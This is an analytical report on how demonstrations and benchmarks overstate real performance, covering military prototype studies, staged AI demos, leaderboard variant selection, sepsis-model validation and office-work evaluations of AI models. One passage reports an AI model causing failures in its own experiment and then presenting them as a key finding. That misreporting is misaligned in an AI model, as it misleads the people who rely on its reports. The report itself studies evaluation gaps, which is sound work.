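In RAND's 1992 study of prototypes, Drezner instead examined whether building them led to smaller delays and overruns. Drezner used the information on 287 systems and the survey of 41 programmes mainly to describe how the Pentagon used prototypes. He could not use the 287 systems to measure the effect of prototypes, because he had included only programmes that seemed to have them. To compare these with programmes that had none, he used the Selected Acquisition Reports, which the Pentagon sends to Congress on major programmes.

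| Average outcome | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from programme start to first delivery | 102 months | 91 months |
| Delay in first delivery | 14 months | 6 months |
| Growth in development cost | 43% | 18% |
| Growth in production cost | 28% | 17% |
| Growth in total cost | 30% | 16% |

The times come from 61 aerospace programmes and the cost figures from about 80 programmes of all kinds. Programmes with prototypes did worse on every measure, but the results varied so much that most of the differences were not statistically significant. The difference in total time was significant only at the 10% level, a fairly loose standard.

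The cost averages also give more weight to expensive programmes, so a single large one can change the result. Average cost growth was 27% for aircraft programmes without prototypes and 18% for those with prototypes. When Drezner removed the F-111, the average for programmes without prototypes fell to 13%, which made prototypes appear to increase cost growth rather than reduce it.

Every helicopter programme in the cost data had prototypes. None of the eight ship programmes did, and their costs grew by only 6% on average. Comparing all the programmes with prototypes to all those without is therefore partly a comparison of helicopters with ships.

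If managers favour prototypes for riskier programmes, the comparison is also biased against prototypes. Suppose risky programmes overrun by 40% without prototypes and 25% with them, while simple programmes overrun by 15% either way. If only the risky programmes build prototypes, a researcher will find average overruns of 25% with prototypes and 15% without. Prototypes will look harmful even though they reduced overruns in those programmes by 15 percentage points.

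The date of the original cost estimate can also distort the comparison. For example, officials might expect a missile to cost $100 million until a prototype shows that it will cost $130 million. The programme will record 30% cost growth if they set the official estimate before the prototype flies, but none if they set it afterwards. The missile, its final cost and the usefulness of the prototype are the same in both cases.

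The 1994 audit by the DoD Inspector General, which faulted five of six programmes, avoided these problems because it didn't measure how well the finished weapons worked. The auditors read plans, contracts and test reports, and judged whether officials had used prototypes properly. They concluded that the Pentagon was taking a greater risk of starting full development before anyone had shown that a design would work. Their findings are useful evidence about how officials managed programmes.

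The F-22 fighter, which they named as a noteworthy case of prototyping, shows why that matters. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix the aircraft's quality problems and help it meet its reliability requirements, according to a GAO report quoted by the National Research Council. GAO said this happened because the Pentagon had put other requirements ahead of reliability during development.

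### The evidence on the 2009 law

The 2009 law on competitive prototypes gave researchers a new group of programmes to study. Fast compared each weapon's latest unit cost with the estimate made at the start of full development. Unit costs fell in eight of the 11 programmes with prototypes and available figures, and in four of the seven without prototypes. Fast credited early competition with lower unit costs.

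That difference depends heavily on how Fast classified one programme, the ground control system for the newest GPS satellites. Its unit cost rose by 21.2%, the largest increase in the study, and Fast counted it among the programmes without prototypes. GAO's *Weapon Systems* (2017) counts it among those with competitive prototypes. Moving this one programme removes the difference between the groups:

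| Classification | Programmes | Unit cost fell | Unit cost rose | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast's | With prototypes | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| Fast's | Without prototypes | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| GPS system moved | With prototypes | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| GPS system moved | Without prototypes | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Fast and GAO also disagree about several other programmes, including an F-22 upgrade and the Littoral Combat Ship, and reclassifying those would change the shares again. Fast relied on documents because programme offices might give biased answers to questionnaires, and found no record of a GPS prototype. GAO reviewed documents and also interviewed officials. According to GAO, the GPS contractors had built models that could control satellites but lacked the system's security procedures, so it is debatable whether the models count as a prototype of the system.

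GAO examined 22 programmes that had planned to enter full development between December 2009 and February 2016. Seventeen had built prototypes first, 12 of them competitively. Officials from 16 of the 17 said the benefits had been worth the cost. These officials knew their programmes well but were judging their own work.

GAO found that nine of the 11 prototype programmes with cost data had about as much growth in research and development costs as the five programmes without prototypes. Six of nine had similar delays. The GPS system was one of the exceptions, as its research and development costs grew by 49% and its development schedule by 163%. The other exception on cost was an Army air-defence system, where costs rose by 60%. Officials from these two programmes told GAO that they could have learned more from prototypes that were closer to the real system or dealt better with the main risks.

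According to GAO, riskier programmes built more extensive prototypes, while the five programmes that built none relied on existing technology and known designs. GAO therefore saw the similar outcomes as a sign that prototypes had reduced risk in the harder programmes. This is plausible, and it fits the example above, in which prototypes help but a simple comparison hides the benefit. But GAO had no risky programmes without prototypes for comparison. Several programmes were also years from completion, so their costs and schedules could still change.

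The choice of outcome can also affect whether a programme counts as one of the law's successes. The Small Diameter Bomb II had the largest fall in unit cost among Fast's prototype programmes, at 21.3%, but its development took 93% longer than planned, according to GAO's figures.

In 2015, Congress replaced the requirement for competitive prototypes with a preference for them where practicable. The requirement had applied for only about six years, less time than many major weapons take to develop.

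### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a weapon's performance in a pre-award demonstration with its performance in service. The National Research Council's chart begins after the award and ends with the operational test. Drezner, Fast and GAO compared costs and schedules, not performance. Drezner wrote that "we cannot measure the effectiveness of a system in operational use" and used costs and delays as the best objective measures available.

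To fill the gap, researchers would need each competitor's pre-award scores and test conditions, and measurements of the winner in service taken in the same way. They would also need a record of design changes, because later improvements could otherwise hide an overstated demonstration result. With enough contests, they could estimate how far demonstrations overstate performance.

It would be harder to find out whether the best performers win. The losing design seldom enters service, so researchers usually can't compare its performance there with the winner's. They could compare winners from different contests, but only if those weapons did similar jobs and took similar tests. The winners' test scores would also tend to be high and close together, making it harder to see whether better scores went with better performance in service.

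*Summary of Findings and Recommendations From the National Research Council Report* (Fries, 2015) includes two proposals to the Pentagon from the panel Fries chaired: to collect reliability data on every weapon after deployment, and to build a database of each system's reliability at successive stages of development, together with the test conditions. The database would let researchers properly study the gap between developmental and operational test results, but it would not necessarily include pre-award demonstrations.

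Fries ended his 2015 presentation with a slide on the panel's impact, which read "Sponsors happy!" and had question marks after the Pentagon's processes and the reliability of individual programmes. In *Improving Defense Acquisition*, Wong, Younossi and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 RAND reports and found that the Pentagon still needed better data on how it buys weapons, a need they noted a 1986 RAND report had also raised. They also warned that officials often start new reforms before anyone has fully assessed the old ones.

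## Case reports: curated AI demonstrations and benchmark entries

Nobody seems to keep records of AI demonstrations comparable to the Pentagon's records of weapon programmes. Most of what is publicly known comes from individual cases that lawsuits, regulators or journalists exposed. The companies were often trying to impress investors or the public rather than a purchasing agency, but the same methods would work on any buyer.

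### Edited and rehearsed films

In 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X with the caption "The car is driving itself." Testifying in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's director of Autopilot software, described how Tesla made the video. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), Tesla staged it to show abilities that the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one. Boing Boing (2023) reported that the car followed a predetermined route and that human drivers took control at times. Fortune (2023) reported that the car crashed into a fence during test runs along that route.

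Elluswamy testified that the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system" and not what customers could buy in 2016. That would be a fair purpose for a research film, but the caption was in the present tense. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a lawyer's review of American enforcement against misleading AI claims, advises companies to support present-tense claims with evidence about the current product. A buyer could have exposed the problem by choosing a new route on the day and riding along. A log of every earlier run on the filmed route would have shown the crash and the interventions.

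Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model appeared to show the model talking with a person and reacting to what it saw in real time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, Google disclosed in a footnote that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. The footnote did not mention that the model had received typed prompts and still images rather than speech and live video. Google disclosed this in a blog post published at the same time, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The missile contractors Boeing and TRW had similarly described their sensor's faults in the body of a report while using the word "excellent" in the summary.

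Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the Gemini video was "completely real" because the prompts and answers were real. The video could therefore be good evidence that Gemini could answer those typed questions about those pictures, but it was poor evidence about live conversation because somebody had already picked the useful frame and written the question. A buyer could have asked for the exact inputs, or put its own objects in front of a camera and talked to the model.

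### People doing the work of the software

The company behind the shopping app Nate promised one-tap purchases on any retailer's website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below consists of allegations.

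According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to intervene. He replied in February 2020 that automation succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to his company's target customers. Contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were in fact completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million that April.

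An employee of the fund had tried the app before the fund invested, and the purchase appeared to go through. But an order looks the same to the customer whether a program or a person filled in the address. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

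It mattered to the investors whether software or call-centre staff typed in the orders, because software, unlike a call centre, can take on another million orders cheaply. Shoppers may not have cared. The demonstration may have been an accurate guide to whether an order would arrive but a very misleading guide to the cost of filling orders on a large scale.

Nate had the figure that investors needed, its automation rate. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger in a message that the rate was "essentially zero", according to the SEC. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard that displayed the rate and told people the data was a trade secret. A buyer could have made access to that dashboard a condition of the deal and treated a refusal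 as a warning sign.

It could also have placed many orders at once from accounts that the company did not recognise. If a contractor needed three minutes per order and the call centre had 300 contractors, a thousand simultaneous orders would take ten minutes to clear. Saniger had told another investor that the average order took ten seconds.

The SEC says that from autumn 2021 Nate completed a significant share of orders without manual work, but it used bots that could handle only the websites its engineers had trained them on. A news article cast doubt on its technology in June 2022, and the company closed in January 2023. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

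Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). By June 2026 neither case had reached trial. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) lists a September deadline for motions and a November 5 conference in the criminal case. The firm considers it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so it may be the first in which a defendant contests such evidence in court.

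Products already sold to businesses can also rely on hidden human labour. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. According to the consultancy StoneTurn, the SEC said Presto had not disclosed how much human intervention the system needed, or that another company owned the speech recognition technology. A restaurant chain could have asked what share of orders the system completed without human intervention, and who supplied the model.

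### A version that customers could not get

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In early April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it that good, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025). Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released.

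The operators responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they said that Meta's reading of their rules was not what they expected of a supplier, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. They published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the released version to the site. That month, TechCrunch reported that the released version ranked 32nd.

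The label contained the word "Experimental", so Meta had partly disclosed the difference. But the second-place ranking was worthless to a buyer trying to assess the product on sale. A buyer with access to the product can address this problem at little cost by demanding the exact identifier of the version behind each published score, then running a sample of the same prompts on the version named in the contract.

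### Private entries and published winners

A larger dispute about the same website, Chatbot Arena, began that month. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 suppliers and found that the site let some companies test several unnamed variants of a model and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles.

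The researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 to count the private variants, including the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 variants to Meta before Llama 4's release and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

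The operators, now called Arena, dispute that this was favouritism. They say in their reply that they published their testing policy in March 2024, that any supplier may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that they helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if every supplier had the same opportunity, readers of the ranking could not see how many entries each published score had beaten.

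The sides disagree much more about how far private testing raises a score. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead on Arena's scale should win about 64% of its battles against the other model, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%. Singh and colleagues simulated a supplier that tests more and more variants with an average score of 1200 and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary but about 50 points for 20 in the body of their paper, and the two figures can't both be right.

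Arena objects that the size of the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site, with two pairs of Cohere's models.

| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Other models ranked between them |
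|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 | 1052 | 17 | 4 |
| Two different variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 | 1059 | 38 | 9 |

The scores in the first pair differ only by luck. Each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and Arena correctly points out that the two ranges overlap, so the gap is within ordinary noise. But a supplier exploits that noise when it picks the best of several results. If the margins are the usual 95% ones, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes correct this gradually. If the site pools old and new votes, half of the error remains once there are as many new votes as old ones.

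The second pair may differ in quality as well as luck. If voters really prefer one variant, its higher score is not an error, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help suppliers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument is persuasive for a company that wants a pleasant general chatbot, but less so for a hospital that wants accurate notes, because the selected variant may be the best at winning votes and no better at anything else.

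Training on data from the site raises the same concern. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling those on the site, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlated 98.6% with the site's rankings. But that correlation may weaken once suppliers train for the test, in line with Goodhart's law.

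Private testing could inflate a model's ranking or reverse the order of two models. In one of the simulations, a weaker family of models that could enter many variants overtook a stronger family that could enter only one.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the supplier had tested more than ten models in parallel. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, now treats any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has received enough new ones. A supplier that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles.

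These rules deal fairly well with luck and with what Meta did. But suppliers may still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the supplier. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and setting a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena also still gives suppliers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. A buyer relying on a ranking should therefore ask the supplier how many variants it entered, what each one scored, and how the winning variant did on votes cast after its release.

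### A dogfight with perfect information

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five rounds, with guns as the only weapon.

The conditions, which nobody hid, favoured the program. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and motion, which a pilot in the air has to work out by eye and from imperfect sensors. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move. The program manoeuvred and aimed extremely well with complete information about the fight, but the result did not show how much of that skill it would retain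 with incomplete information.

DARPA then tested AI programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly with safety pilots on board. The first flights were in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. It also said its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests that moving from a simulator to a real jet took a lot of work.

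DARPA did not say who had won. The flights are good evidence that an AI program can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft within safety rules, but they don't show whether the five-nil result would be repeated in real flight. A buyer impressed by the 2020 contest could have asked for a rematch in the same simulator, with late and inaccurate information about the opponent and a penalty for breaking the training rules. That would have cost far less than a flight test.

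### Failures in Anduril's tests

By contrast, the failures of Anduril, an American company that makes drones and military software, became public. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had stopped moving during a Navy exercise off California that May. A ground test had damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet drone, and a test of its Anvil anti-drone system had started a fire in Oregon. According to the newspaper, Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets.

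Anduril replied that it tests constantly and fails often, as is normal in weapons development. This is a good argument about failures in tests. A company that tests twice as often will have more failures to report. The Army would have been better off if tests had exposed the Sergeant York's faults before it started buying the gun. Punishing every failure would also encourage suppliers to stage easier tests.

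The argument is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were already using the drones in combat. Even in development, a failure is useful only if somebody finds the cause and fixes it. A buyer could ask for a complete list of trials, with the software version and conditions of each, the cause of every failure and the result of a repeat test after the repair. If the same faults recurred, the company's explanation would be less convincing. The press reports cover too few tests to show whether this happened, and they don't give the total number.

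### Why exposed cases give no rate of deception

The US Federal Trade Commission brought more than a dozen cases over exaggerated or invented AI abilities in 2025, according to Fleischaker. Many involved claims made to other businesses. The advertising industry's own review body lists as a recurring problem demonstrations that imply performance a product can't consistently deliver. Neither source can be used to estimate how common misleading demonstrations are, because nobody knows how many demonstrations took place or what share of the misleading ones were discovered.

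Suppose buyers and investors watched 10,000 demonstrations in a year and 15 were later found to be deceptive. The true rate of deception would be 0.3% if half of all deceptive demonstrations are discovered, but 15% if only one in a hundred is.

The chance of exposure also varies widely between cases. Tesla's engineer testified nearly six years after the video appeared, because the family of someone who had died sued and lawyers could question him. Meta's entry drew attention within days because thousands of people could try the released model. A supplier that rehearses for a private demonstration in a government office faces neither risk, so such cases are probably underrepresented.

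Any count also depends on how deception is defined. Google maintains that its video was real, and Saniger denies the charges. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 over claims about AI that the SEC found false, without admitting or denying the findings, according to Quinn Emanuel.

To estimate how often demonstrations are curated, a researcher would have to sample them at random and repeat each one under the buyer's control. The Ontario audit of AI scribes came closer to this than any of the cases above because it covered every approved supplier, but it did not establish whether any supplier had submitted the best of several runs.

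## Observation: AI test scores compared with results in use

Hospitals have repeatedly measured one AI product's performance on their own patients, after its maker had published its own figures. Nobody has done the same for demonstrations in general.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, an American company whose software holds hospitals' patient records, offers a program that searches those records for signs of sepsis and gives each patient a risk score, which it updates throughout the stay. Hundreds of American hospitals have installed the program.

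Researchers usually grade programs that predict sepsis by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the drop in AUC as a reason to test such models in each setting where doctors will use them.

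Michigan's poor result was not unusual. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled the outside studies of several Epic products, including one that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions.

| Epic product | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled AUROC from outside studies | Size of the outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76–0.83, from three sites | 0.65 (range of uncertainty 0.61–0.70) | 922,754 |
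| Readmission model | 0.73, from one site | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 145,595 |

The sepsis model lost roughly half of its advantage over chance, while the readmission model lost about an eighth. A hospital that had learned from the readmission model to trust Epic's figures would have badly overestimated the sepsis model, so buyers can't apply one standard correction to everything a supplier sells. The sepsis model was also the better of the two at separating patients by Epic's figures, but the worse by the outside figures. The models predict different things, so a hospital could use both, but one deciding which to install first might have compared these figures.

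The readmission result is less secure than the sepsis result, because three of its five studies had serious weaknesses that could have biased them. None of the sepsis studies had such weaknesses, but their results varied far more than chance would explain. The review attributes 99.7% of the variation to real differences between the studies. The pooled figure of 0.65 is therefore good reason to doubt Epic's range, but it is a poor guide to what another hospital will find.

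### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the program's first version. Epic's claim holds at the top of that range, but at the bottom the program performs slightly worse than chance. Some of the spread comes from how researchers designed the tests.

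Hospital records contain information about what doctors and nurses are doing as well as how the patient is. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order appears in the record. A program that uses these records can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, and so correctly predict sepsis in patients whose doctors already suspect it.

Yang and colleagues describe a study that measured how much this matters. The first version of the program had an AUROC of 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. The program can fairly use the doctor's order, because it has the order when it makes its prediction, but relying on it is a serious problem for a hospital that bought the program to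 catch what its doctors had missed. Yang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole drop to the doctors' contribution, since leaving out the later predictions changes which patients and moments remain in the sample.

Researchers must also choose what counts as one prediction. A patient who stays for five days may receive hundreds of scores, and researchers can grade each one separately or grade only the patient's highest. Grading only the highest gives credit for a warning that came just before the diagnosis, when it was of little use. It also gives patients with long stays more chances at a high score. A supplier could choose whichever method makes its system look better without misreporting anything.

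### What the revised model shows

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used a formula with the same fixed weights at every hospital. The second uses a different definition of sepsis and a large set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than the 2021 result. The objection about doctors' orders is also much weaker now. Yang and colleagues report that the range fell just slightly, to 0.80–0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood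 of very sick patients. The 2021 result does not describe the product that Epic now sells, because that test was of a different program.

Even so, results differed a lot among the four health systems, and staff received many alerts, most of them false. A program can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alerts. Suppose 50 patients in every 1,000 develop sepsis, and the program flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. Those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores follow bell curves. The program would correctly flag 40 patients and wrongly flag about 142, so nearly four alerts in five would be false. A hospital that had seen only the AUROC would probably hire too few nurses to handle the alerts.

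Local training also limits what a demonstration can prove, because the program a hospital will use doesn't exist until the hospital has trained it. Good results at another hospital show that Epic's method can work, but give only a rough idea of how well it will work at the hospital buying it. The study advises hospitals to validate the model locally, plan how staff will handle false alerts, and arrange to silence repeated ones.

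All these figures measure how well the program sorts patients. Randomised trials are needed to show whether patients do better when doctors receive the alerts.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

A setting that trades missed cases against false alarms also matters in security screening. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so that people don't have to empty their pockets. In tests by a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, the scanner missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%), the BBC later reported. The sample was small, but ten misses were enough to show that the scanner did not reliably stop knives.

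In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the case in a November 2024 complaint that accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. According to the FTC, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and half of its alarms were then false. Evolv settled, accepting a ban on unsupported claims and letting some schools cancel their contracts, but maintained that the FTC had objected to its past marketing and not to its technology.

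New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. Over 30 days at 20 stations, police scanned 2,749 people, found 12 knives and no guns, and recorded 118 false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% if calculated as a share of people scanned, which is the figure a passenger cares about. But 91% of alarms were false, and an officer needs that figure to decide how seriously to take an alarm.

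The pilot could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because police did not search passengers who set off no alarm. It therefore did not test the most important claim, that the scanners catch weapons, and they may have done this better or worse than in Mississippi. Evolv's chief executive had also told investors that subways were not a good use for the product. To measure the miss rate, a buyer would have had to send in testers carrying dummy weapons, with the scanners at the sensitivity staff would use every day. Otherwise a supplier can show excellent detection at one sensitivity and very few false alarms at another.

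### The evaluation gap in general-purpose models

A sepsis program has one task, so hospitals can at least agree on what to measure. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, do thousands of tasks, and their makers advertise them with benchmark scores that cover only a few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the result the "evaluation gap".

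Their report's executive summary states that performance on pre-deployment tests fails to "reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The introduction to the first chapter makes a narrower claim, that such results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The broader claim would also cover a test that ranked models in the wrong order.

They say this is because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, and the National Research Council's panel found something similar for Army weapons. One weakness they list is that models struggle to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A benchmark made of short questions will barely measure this. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time looks nearly perfect on single questions, but if it can't notice and repair its errors, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time.

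Bengio and colleagues summarised other people's research, published before December 2025, and did not quantify the gap. Most of the measurements below are newer. They mostly support the claim about level, but the evidence about order is more mixed.

### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, is unusually well placed to study the gap between test scores and results in use. It publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, and it can also give models some of its own work to do.

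In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models under conditions much closer to a first week in a job than to an exam. It gave them 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the planning of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It then had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

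Staff graded the work by hand against a list of what they would require from a colleague. A model's score is the share of those items it met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of work behind the leading models' 65% average if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models being studied. An evaluator who checked only whether the report had a results section would have given it credit.

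Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models.

| Round | Models | Epoch's benchmark index | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

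The October leaders tied on Epoch's work, although their index scores differed a little. In November the leaders were 17 points apart on the work despite roughly equal index scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2's 174 was a record, so Astra must have gained several points on the index between the two rounds, yet its average on Epoch's work stayed at 65%. Small differences on the index are evidently of little use in deciding which model Epoch should hire.

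Fable 5.2's 17-point lead in October's round is an average over only 11 tasks. If the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems reasonable for work this varied, that average has a standard error of 9 points. The true gap could then be anything from roughly zero to more than 35 points. Fable 5.2 is probably the better model for Epoch, but the 17-point figure is not a reliable measure of how much better.

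The results show the models' level of performance more clearly than their ranking. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Neither of the two leading models would therefore produce usable work without supervision, but Fable would probably save more time for a manager who has time to correct drafts.

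GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a different set of 206 tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, despite doing badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Its predecessor was similarly uneven. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Epoch's separate scores put GPT-6 Astra at a record 170 for mathematics but at 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An overall index averages such strengths and weaknesses, so it is of little use to an employer who needs one kind of work.

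### Where scores do predict

Benchmarks are still good at separating models that are far apart in ability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by six or seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October. They also struggled with Epoch's office tasks, including the clearly defined ones on which the closed models did best.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives similar evidence over time. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. In the first results, in 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of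 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Models have improved on freelance work as well as on benchmarks, but their success rate is still far below what most benchmark scores would lead a client to expect.

Statisticians have a standard explanation for why a test can work across a wide range and fail among the leaders, which they call restriction of range. Let *r* be the correlation between test scores and results in use across all models, and let *v* be the spread of scores among the finalists divided by the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the finalists is:

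*r*′ = *rv* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*v*²)

With *r* at 0.9 and *v* at one fifth, *r*′ is only 0.38. A supplier can therefore truthfully cite a study showing that a benchmark predicts usefulness with a correlation of 0.9, even though the benchmark may be a weak guide to the shortlist from which buyers nearly always choose.

Public tasks are a further problem because suppliers can tune for them. GDPval is a public benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, wrote a private extension of GDPval and published five models' scores on both versions. All five scored 13 to 27 points lower on the private tasks. Claude Fable 5 went from last on the public version to first on the private one. The order of the other four on the public version was not very meaningful, because only 1.5 points separated them.

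Two of Mercor's five models also have scores on the freelance projects, which allows a small check of which version was the better guide.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private extension | Freelance projects automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

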